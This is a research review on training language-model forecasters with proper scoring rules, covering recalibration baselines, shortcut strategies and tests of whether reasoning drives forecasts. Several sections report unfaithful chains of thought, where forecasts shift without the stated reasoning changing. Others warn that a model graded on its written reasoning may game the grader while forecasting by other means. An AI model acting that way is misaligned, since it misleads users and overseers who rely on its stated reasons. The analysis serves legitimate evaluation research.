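Without Mantic's research and scenario tools, the same model gained only 3 points from training and never reached 38.6. Like the trained reader in *AlphaBet*, it gained more when it had evidence. But Mantic removed the research and the tools together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

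Mantic's gain of 7.2 points is about 0.050 per question on the ordinary log score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained the same model on the log score, with fixed news summaries, and gained 0.045. That training seems mainly to have corrected the untrained model's tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes". If the untrained model had the same tendency on Mantic's questions, subtracting a constant from the log odds of every forecast would have produced some of the 7.2 points.

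### Recalibrating the untrained model

A direct test of how much training adds would give the untrained model the benefit of recalibration. It would work as follows:

1. Collect the untrained model's forecasts on the training questions.
2. Fit a simple correction to those forecasts and their outcomes.
3. Apply the correction, unchanged, to the untrained model's forecasts on the test questions.
4. Compare the result with the trained model, using the same articles and the same number of forecasts per question.

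Any advantage the trained model keeps can't come from simple reshaping. Correcting the trained model in the same way would make the comparison fairer, since it may also still be somewhat miscalibrated.

The usual correction is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds of each forecast by one constant, as temperature scaling does, and then adds a second constant. The second constant can correct a general tendency to say "yes" too often. The AUC stays the same as long as the multiplier is positive.

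The constants in a correction must come from data. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) followed earlier work in multiplying the log odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%, on the theory that language models stay too close to 50%. The average Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This is only weak evidence about how well a correction fitted to data would have worked.

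The way recalibration is fitted can also make it look more effective than it is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) corrected each forecast with constants fitted to all the others. As the paper acknowledges, these could include forecasts of the same question on different dates, so its results may be optimistic. A fair test must fit the constants only to forecasts of other questions. The paper also tried a separate adjustment for each source of questions, because its forecaster was overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from an economic database. This correction accounts for differences between categories of questions, which makes it a harder baseline for a trained model to beat, but it still adds no information about individual events.

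The main comparisons in *AlphaBet*, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* and Mantic's post all lack this control. Xu and colleagues call for it, with the same data, model and amount of computing on both sides, and cite a case in which an external calibrator beat fine-tuning for forecasting. In the five-rule experiment, recalibration couldn't have produced the small rise in AUC, so a modest part of the gain would probably remain with this control.

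In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran the control on biology instead of world events. In their benchmark, a model is given a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells, and up to 16 results from related experiments. It then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true, and always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

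Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol separated true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were no better than that constant forecast's. Their probabilities were generally too low. Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of models without the special training by 0.077 to 0.102. It improved the scores of the models Igoe and colleagues trained on proper scores by only 0.001 to 0.007, because training had already made most of that correction.

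Training also improved the ranking, which Platt scaling couldn't do. The best trained model, a version of Qwen3-30B that outputs a probability directly, had an AUC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with Opus 5's AUC would have a Brier score of about 0.205 on these questions. Recalibrating Opus 5 would therefore have closed most of the gap between it and the trained model, leaving about 0.03.

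Recalibration needs known outcomes, which Igoe and colleagues give as the reason it can't replace training. But training on a proper score needs them too, and far more of them. Recalibrating with Platt scaling means fitting only two constants, while these models trained on 32,000 cases in each of three fields.

Each new experimental result moved the untrained Qwen model's log odds about eight times as far as the outcomes justified when the model answered without reasoning first. After training on the Brier score, the changes were close to the right size. This looks like better use of the evidence, but shrinking all the log odds by a constant factor would also have corrected the average size of the changes. The higher AUC is stronger evidence that the model learned to use the results in the prompt better, although it could also reflect knowledge of genes and drugs gained in training.

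Igoe and colleagues also trained the model on two of the three fields and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over to the new field, but its ability to rank hypotheses didn't. Depending on the field, it kept between 26% and 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score. They acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over only because exactly half of the hypotheses were true in every field. Base rates differ widely between sets of questions about world events, so a forecaster calibrated on one set may need recalibrating on the next.

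## Whether a good score shows good reasoning

Suppose a forecaster trained on a proper score does better than before on questions it has never seen. It is natural to conclude that training taught it to reason better about the future. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. Once a forecaster is calibrated, only more resolution can improve its score.
2. Resolution requires information about individual outcomes.
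3. On new questions, a forecaster can get that information only by inference from evidence.
4. Training strengthens whatever produced the better score.

If all four premises are true, training on a proper score strengthens inference from evidence, which is a large part of what people mean by good reasoning. The premises about inference and training are much weaker than those about calibration and information, which are close to being theorems.

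### What the mathematics supports

The premise about calibration follows from Murphy's decomposition and from Bröcker's version of it for other strictly proper rules. Once the reliability term is zero, a forecaster can improve the score only by increasing resolution.

But the premise doesn't cover improvements made on the way to calibration, and much of trained forecasters' progress comes from those. In the five-rule experiment, reducing bias accounted for more than half of the improvement under every rule. The argument therefore applies only to any advantage a trained model still has over a recalibrated version of the untrained one, and few developers have measured that advantage.

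Resolution requires information about outcomes, but that information need not be specific to individual events. A forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones by knowing only what kind of event each question is about.

### Resolution without much inference

The lookup table of category base rates, described earlier, had a skill score of 8% without using evidence about any particular event. A forecaster can also score above zero by using only the deadlines. Suppose half of a test's questions ask whether something will happen within a year, and 20% of those events happen. The other half ask about the same kinds of event within two weeks. If the events are equally likely at any time of year, only about 0.9% of these happen. A forecaster that looks only at the deadline can give 20% to the one-year questions and 0.9% to the two-week questions, and its skill score will be almost 10%.

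The forecaster *Cournot-Cold 8B*, from Laplace AI Research, receives the question, the resolution criteria, the date on which the question should resolve and the forecast date, but no news, search results or market price. It outputs a probability without writing any reasoning. It can still draw on facts that the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, learned from its original training text. A related model with half as many weights, trained on the same 81,870 questions, is statistically indistinguishable from it. A model like this would be a good baseline for forecasters that read the news, since any resolution it achieves can't come from the articles.

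Defenders of the argument can reply that using base rates is good reasoning. Telling the Future lists the ability to ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates as one of AI's main advantages over people. This reply is fair for a forecaster that looks up how often ceasefire talks have succeeded and then examines how the current talks differ. It is less convincing for a model that has learned that questions with short deadlines usually resolve "no". Its probabilities would be wrong as soon as question writers changed their habits.

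A model can also score well by predicting market prices instead of judging events itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* trained small models on the 512 yes/no questions with the most trading on Polymarket, using the current market price as the target instead of the outcome. A model with 1.5 billion weights came closer to the market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The thesis treats prices on busy markets as the best available estimate of the true probabilities, which is reasonable. But the test measured agreement with the market, and the prompts contained summaries by another model with internet access, which may have mentioned the odds. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model judges events well or has become good at guessing what traders think.

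A model may also recall the answer instead of reasoning its way to it. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can do this on more and more old questions, because each generation trains on more recent text.

Even a forecaster that uses its evidence may draw only simple inferences from it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained by reinforcement learning on the open-ended questions behind OpenForecaster. The 8-billion-parameter version gave the right answer 86–94% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned that answer, and 26–33% of the time when they didn't. Part of this gap is probably because questions are easier when their answers are already in the news. But the model also seems to get many of its answers by choosing among the names it has just read. That takes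 some judgment, but less than working out who might become prime minister when no article names the right person.

Trained forecasters may still make some inferences. In *AlphaBet*, the trained model made better forecasts than the untrained one from the same articles, and some of that advantage may come from better reading. But the premise fails as a general rule, so a developer who wants to claim better inference has to rule out each of the shortcuts.

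### What a single outcome reinforces

GRPO reinforces a whole rollout, including any muddled argument in it, which is a problem for the premise about training. *OpenForecaster* gives this as a reason to avoid relying on yes/no questions, where wrong reasoning can lead to a correct guess.

Luck should average out over many questions. Suppose each event in a series has a 40% chance of happening, and a sound argument leads to a forecast of 40% while a flawed one leads to 50%. The flawed forecast gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is 40% of the time. The sound forecast is better by 0.01 per question on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.10 across questions. It therefore takes roughly 380 questions for the sound forecast's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. If the flawed argument leads to 75% instead, about 30 questions are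 enough.

A training set with several thousand questions can therefore correct a common mistake, especially one that distorts the forecast a lot. It is unlikely to correct a mistake that affects a few dozen questions and shifts the forecast by 10 points. If a flawed argument leads to the same 40% forecast as a sound one, no number of questions will correct it, because both receive the same reward.

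*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* tested the effect of such luck on a task where the right reasoning is known. It took simple arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a 1.5-billion-weight model in three ways:

- **Regular:** the reward depended on the correct answer.
- **Randomised:** the correct answer served as a percentage chance, and the reward depended on a single random draw. A problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of counting as 100 and a 60% chance of counting as 0.
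- **Format only:** the reward depended only on writing the answer in the right form.

Under the randomised reward, a model can do well only by solving the problems, since the best report is still the correct answer. In the thesis, two training runs used this reward with different random draws. One came out closer to the regular training, and the other closer to training that rewarded only the format. Two runs of a small model are too few to show how often learning fails, but they show that a model trained on the same reward can learn arithmetic or learn very little, depending on the random draws.

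Xu and colleagues describe a more specific danger, outcome-rationalising reasoning, in which a model may learn to explain what happened instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand. If a bank in the training data cut interest rates, training makes text that argues for a cut more likely, even if the evidence at the time pointed the other way. They also warn that rewards based only on outcomes may, in some set-ups, lead a model to forecast only base rates.

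### The football experiment

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to estimate a team's chance of winning during National Football League (NFL) games, and used the betting market as a standard of comparison. When the reward depended on who won the particular game, training made the model's calibration worse and corrupted its chain of thought. They attribute this to the noise in single outcomes and to the training signal acting on the reasoning text.

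The new reward scores each forecast against the share of past games that teams won from a similar position, instead of against the actual result. Suppose teams have won 60% of games from a certain position. If this team goes on to win, a reward based on the result is higher for a rollout that forecast 90% than for one that forecast 60%. A reward based on the past win rate is higher for the 60% forecast whether the team wins or loses. The win rate is only an estimate of the team's chance of winning. But if that chance is 60%, an estimate from 100 independent games has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, while a single result is always 40 or 60 points away.

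To protect the reasoning, Singh and colleagues applied the training signal only to the final forecast. The model either gave its probability directly, without a chain of thought, or wrote a chain of thought that they masked out of the update. Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the forecast, training on the forecast can still change the reasoning indirectly, even with a mask. Singh and colleagues nevertheless found that the forecast followed from the reasoning after masked training, but not after ordinary training.

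With the new reward, the model that answered directly, without writing any reasoning, matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model that had received no training on the task. This is an impressive result for a small model, but it provides little support for the idea that a good score shows good reasoning. The small model's Brier score was the same as the general-purpose model's. A tabular estimator, which works from a table of past results, also got that score, so the score can't be evidence of much inference.

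The general-purpose model had the same Brier score as the other model but worse calibration. Murphy's decomposition therefore implies that its resolution was somewhat higher, at least if the scores were equal to enough decimal places. A developer who selected for calibration would have preferred the other model, which was slightly worse at telling likely wins from unlikely ones.

The reward limits what the model can learn. The model earns the most reward by reporting the past win rate for the position, so a model that adjusted its forecast for a quarterback's injury would lose reward if the definition of the position didn't include injuries. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information about the game that neither the model nor the table receives. Masking protects the reasoning from damage, but it also prevents the reward from directly improving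 it, so the gains must come mostly from how the model turns its reasoning into a number.

A study of one sport can show that training on a proper score can damage a model's reasoning, but not how often this happens. Training on single outcomes has improved calibration elsewhere, including in the five-rule experiment and, once GRPO's division was removed, in the gene experiment. The remedy may not work for many other kinds of question either. Football teams have been in similar positions thousands of times, but nobody can look up how often a particular pair of governments has signed a ceasefire from a similar position.

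### Whether the text produced the forecast

Even a sound chain of thought may not be the reason for a model's forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with Eternis-Forecaster by removing news articles from its prompt one at a time. If an article influenced the forecast, removing it should change a chain of thought that reflects the model's actual reasons.

They made 1,303 such removals across 354 questions. In 460 cases, the model's average stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it would between repeated runs on the same prompt. The size of the forecast change was only weakly related to the size of the text change, with a rank correlation of about 0.2.

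These figures are rough. Each forecast was an average of only three answers, so chance will have caused some of the movements of more than 5 points. Measuring change by overlap in words and characters could also miss a small but important edit, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely".

In another test, a version with 32 billion weights had to answer immediately, with its reasoning left blank. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer it most often gave after reasoning. Its confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

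The model may still be reasoning. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes a word, and it may draw useful inferences at that stage, which training may have improved. In that case, the written reasoning is mostly an account of a forecast the model has already made, and is the wrong thing to judge the model by. The experiment doesn't include the model from before this training, so it can't show whether training weakened the link between text and forecast. The link may also be stronger in systems such as *AlphaBet*'s, where the text determines what the system searches for next.

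Sarfati and colleagues also used probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input while its weights stay fixed. They trained one to predict whether the answers of GLM-4.5-Air, the model *AlphaBet* started from, would turn out to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe ranked the right one higher 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's stated confidence. The probe's ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for stated confidence.

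Training on a score may therefore work partly by teaching the model to better express what it already represents internally. That would help users without improving the model's inference. However, the probe learned from nearly 12,000 answers with known outcomes, so part of its advantage may come from learning which kinds of question the model tends to get right.

### Coherence across related questions

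Researchers have looked for tests of reasoning that don't depend on a score. One is coherence, which means that a forecaster's probabilities for related questions are consistent with each other. A forecaster who gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of not passing has made a mistake that anyone can see before the vote.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, measures such mistakes by the profit they offer to a trader. The trader may replace the forecaster's probabilities with better ones and earns the resulting improvement in score. The size of the mistake is the profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. Under the log score, if a is the forecast for an event and b is the forecast for its negation, that profit is:

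−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If the forecaster gives a 60% chance that the bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't, the trader changes both forecasts to 50% and gains 0.041 whether or not the bill passes. The formula gives zero whenever the two forecasts add up to 100%.

The forecaster could also have improved its total score by the amount of the trader's profit, whatever the outcome, so a proper score rewards coherence to some extent. But the incentive is weak for small mistakes. Giving 55% to both an event and its negation worsens the total score by only 0.01, which is easily hidden by the random variation in single outcomes. A training set also seldom contains both a question and its negation. Accordingly, the evidence from trained forecasters is mixed. Chandak and colleagues reported that training made OpenForecaster's long-term forecasts more consistent overall, but less consistent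 between events and their negations.

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation test perfectly, because a and b are both 0.5 and the expression in brackets is 1. It also passes a test that compares deadlines, since it never gives an event a higher chance of happening by March than by June. It fails other checks, such as when three candidates run for one office and its forecasts add up to 150%. It also gives a 50% chance that two events will both happen, although its forecasts of 50% for the first event and 50% for the second if the first happens imply 25%.

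A different trivial forecaster passes all of these consistency checks. Suppose somebody treats a very detailed novel as a true account of the future, giving 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. Their probabilities are perfectly coherent but useless. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* also notes that consistency checks can be gamed. Coherence is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster reasons well, though incoherence is good evidence of a flaw in their reasoning.

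### Updating on new evidence

A good forecaster should also revise its forecasts by the right amount when news arrives. If its beliefs are rational, the expected value of tomorrow's forecast, before the news arrives, should equal today's forecast, and economists and statisticians use this property to test how forecasters update. Somebody at 60% who expects to be at 70% tomorrow should move to 70% now. Statisticians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

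The property has a consequence that is easy to check. Let q₁ be today's forecast and q₂ tomorrow's, and measure a forecast's uncertainty by q(1 − q). If the expected value of q₂ is q₁, then:

expected value of (q₂ − q₁)² = q₁(1 − q₁) − expected value of q₂(1 − q₂)

Both sides equal the expected value of q₂² minus q₁², so a forecast's squared movement should, on average, equal the reduction in its uncertainty. *Analysis of Excess Movement in nflfastR’s Win Probability Prediction Streams* (2022), a blog post about football statistics, describes how the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin applied this test. They found that individual people's forecasts moved somewhat too much and a baseball website's automatic win probabilities moved somewhat too little.

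Here is how the test works for an event that starts at 50%. News then arrives that makes its true chance either 80% or 20%, with equal probability, and finally the event happens or doesn't. The table counts the movement from the first forecast to the final outcome:

| Forecast after the news | Squared movement | Uncertainty removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% (correct) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
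| 95% or 5% (overreaction) | 0.385 | 0.25 | 1.54 |
| 60% or 40% (underreaction) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 50% in both cases | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

A forecaster that ignores the news and stays at 50% passes the test, just as one that interprets the news perfectly does. It would pass even if every event resolved "no", because the final step from 50% to the outcome always has a squared size of 0.25, which equals the uncertainty it removes. If the test stops before the outcome, the constant forecaster also passes, because its forecast never moves and removes no uncertainty.

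A related measure, the Martingale Score, tests whether a forecaster's earlier probability predicts the direction of its revision. For example, a model that starts above 50% and then tends to revise upward as it reasons is entrenching its first opinion. The measure doesn't require outcomes, which makes it attractive for questions about the distant future. But a forecaster that never revises its probabilities shows no pattern for the measure to detect.

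A better test uses evidence whose proper effect is at least roughly known. Sarfati and colleagues inserted one misleading article, written by another AI model, into the prompts for 489 questions. Eternis-Forecaster changed its forecast in response to the article and cited it on 81% of the questions, mentioned the article but resisted it on 15%, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. A constant forecaster would never have been misled, so resistance alone isn't a sign of skill either. The model treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. Its written reasoning accurately reported the fake article's influence, but the inference was poor. Training on a proper score can correct excessive reactions, as it did in the biology experiment by Igoe and colleagues, but simple recalibration could have done much the same there.

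### Transfer to other questions

If training improves reasoning in general, the improvement should carry over to subjects the training didn't cover. Shortcuts should carry over less well, because category base rates and question writers' habits differ between sources.

The published results mostly show that calibration transfers to new subjects better than knowledge does. In the biology experiment, a model trained on two fields remained calibrated in a third, but its ability to rank hypotheses didn't carry over. Eternis-Forecaster shows a similar weakness with world events. On test questions from its usual sources, it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 76% of the time. On questions from the broadcaster Al Jazeera, which differ in theme and format, this fell to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and its ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.18. Writing out its reasoning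 also helped less on unfamiliar questions.

A fall like this doesn't prove that the original skill was a shortcut. Human experts also do worse outside their field, because judging elections well depends on knowing about elections. The Al Jazeera questions also concern late 2025 and early 2026, so the model may have lacked background knowledge. A more convincing test would be to train one model on outcomes and another on the same texts without outcomes, then compare them on a new subject. Xu and colleagues add that nobody has tested OpenForecaster with real money or in tournaments against experts.

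### Rating the reasoning itself

The most direct approach is to read the reasoning and grade it. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 research sessions by leading AI agents on 30 open Polymarket questions. They looked for errors such as overstated evidence and probabilities that changed without good reason. The agents predicted the right outcome about as often in sessions with errors as in sessions without them.

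A correct forecast is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it, at least on a few dozen questions. Chai and colleagues go too far in concluding that outcomes can't reveal errors in reasoning. With 150 sessions and an accuracy of around 70%, the difference in accuracy between two groups of equal size would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and probably more because several sessions shared each question. Sound reasoning could therefore improve accuracy by 10 points without showing up clearly. Errors in reasoning could also make the probabilities worse without changing accuracy.

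They then trained a 35-billion-weight model on the quality of its reasoning instead of on outcomes. Another language model graded each stage of the research on its searches, its treatment of evidence, its inferences, its probabilities and its record of earlier findings. Each of these five parts had three criteria, scored 0, 1 or 2, and the reward was the average on a scale from 0 to 1. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, reduced the reward to −1. The grader saw only what the forecaster had known at the time. These are the Brier scores afterwards:

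| Version | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with a tool for summarising its findings | Not tested | 0.193 |
| Trained on example sessions with the tool | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then rewarded for reasoning with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Then rewarded for reasoning with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that better reasoning produces better scores, which is the reverse of inferring good reasoning from a good score. On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before the reasoning reward, and with only 126 questions the further gain of 0.015 or 0.002 could be due to chance. The ForecastBench gains are larger but differ considerably between the two algorithms. Rewarding well-supported probabilities may also have made the model less overconfident, which recalibration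 could have partly achieved.

If a model's written reasoning is rated, the model can learn to write reasoning that earns a high rating while its forecast comes from somewhere else. The experiments with missing articles suggest this is possible, and Xu and colleagues likewise warn that a coherent chain of thought is not necessarily a faithful one. A rating is most useful when combined with a test of whether the stated reasons influence the forecast. If the model writes that its forecast depends on a particular poll, removing the poll should change the forecast.

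### When accuracy is enough

Many users can reasonably say that they want accurate forecasts and don't care how a model produces them, which is how most people treat weather forecasts. An insurer that prices thousands of similar shipments needs probabilities that match how often losses occur and distinguish safe shipments from risky ones. If a model provides these on live questions, the insurer has little reason to mind that the model relies on base rates or surface cues.

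The reply is strongest when the questions keep coming from the same source and resolve quickly, because the insurer will then notice within months if a shortcut stops working. It is weaker for questions that nobody can score soon, such as whether respiratory infections will halve by 2040. Those forecasts can be trusted only if the method still works in conditions that no test has covered, and a method that relies on the phrasing of short-term questions probably won't.

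A good score also doesn't help people who need reasons. Telling the Future argues that a single probability is hard to use because decision makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. The paper expresses hope that AI forecasters will supply those answers quickly and cheaply. For decision makers, an explanation that has little to do with the forecast is worse than none, because they might act on the wrong cause. They can check an explanation by removing or changing the evidence it cites and asking for a new forecast.
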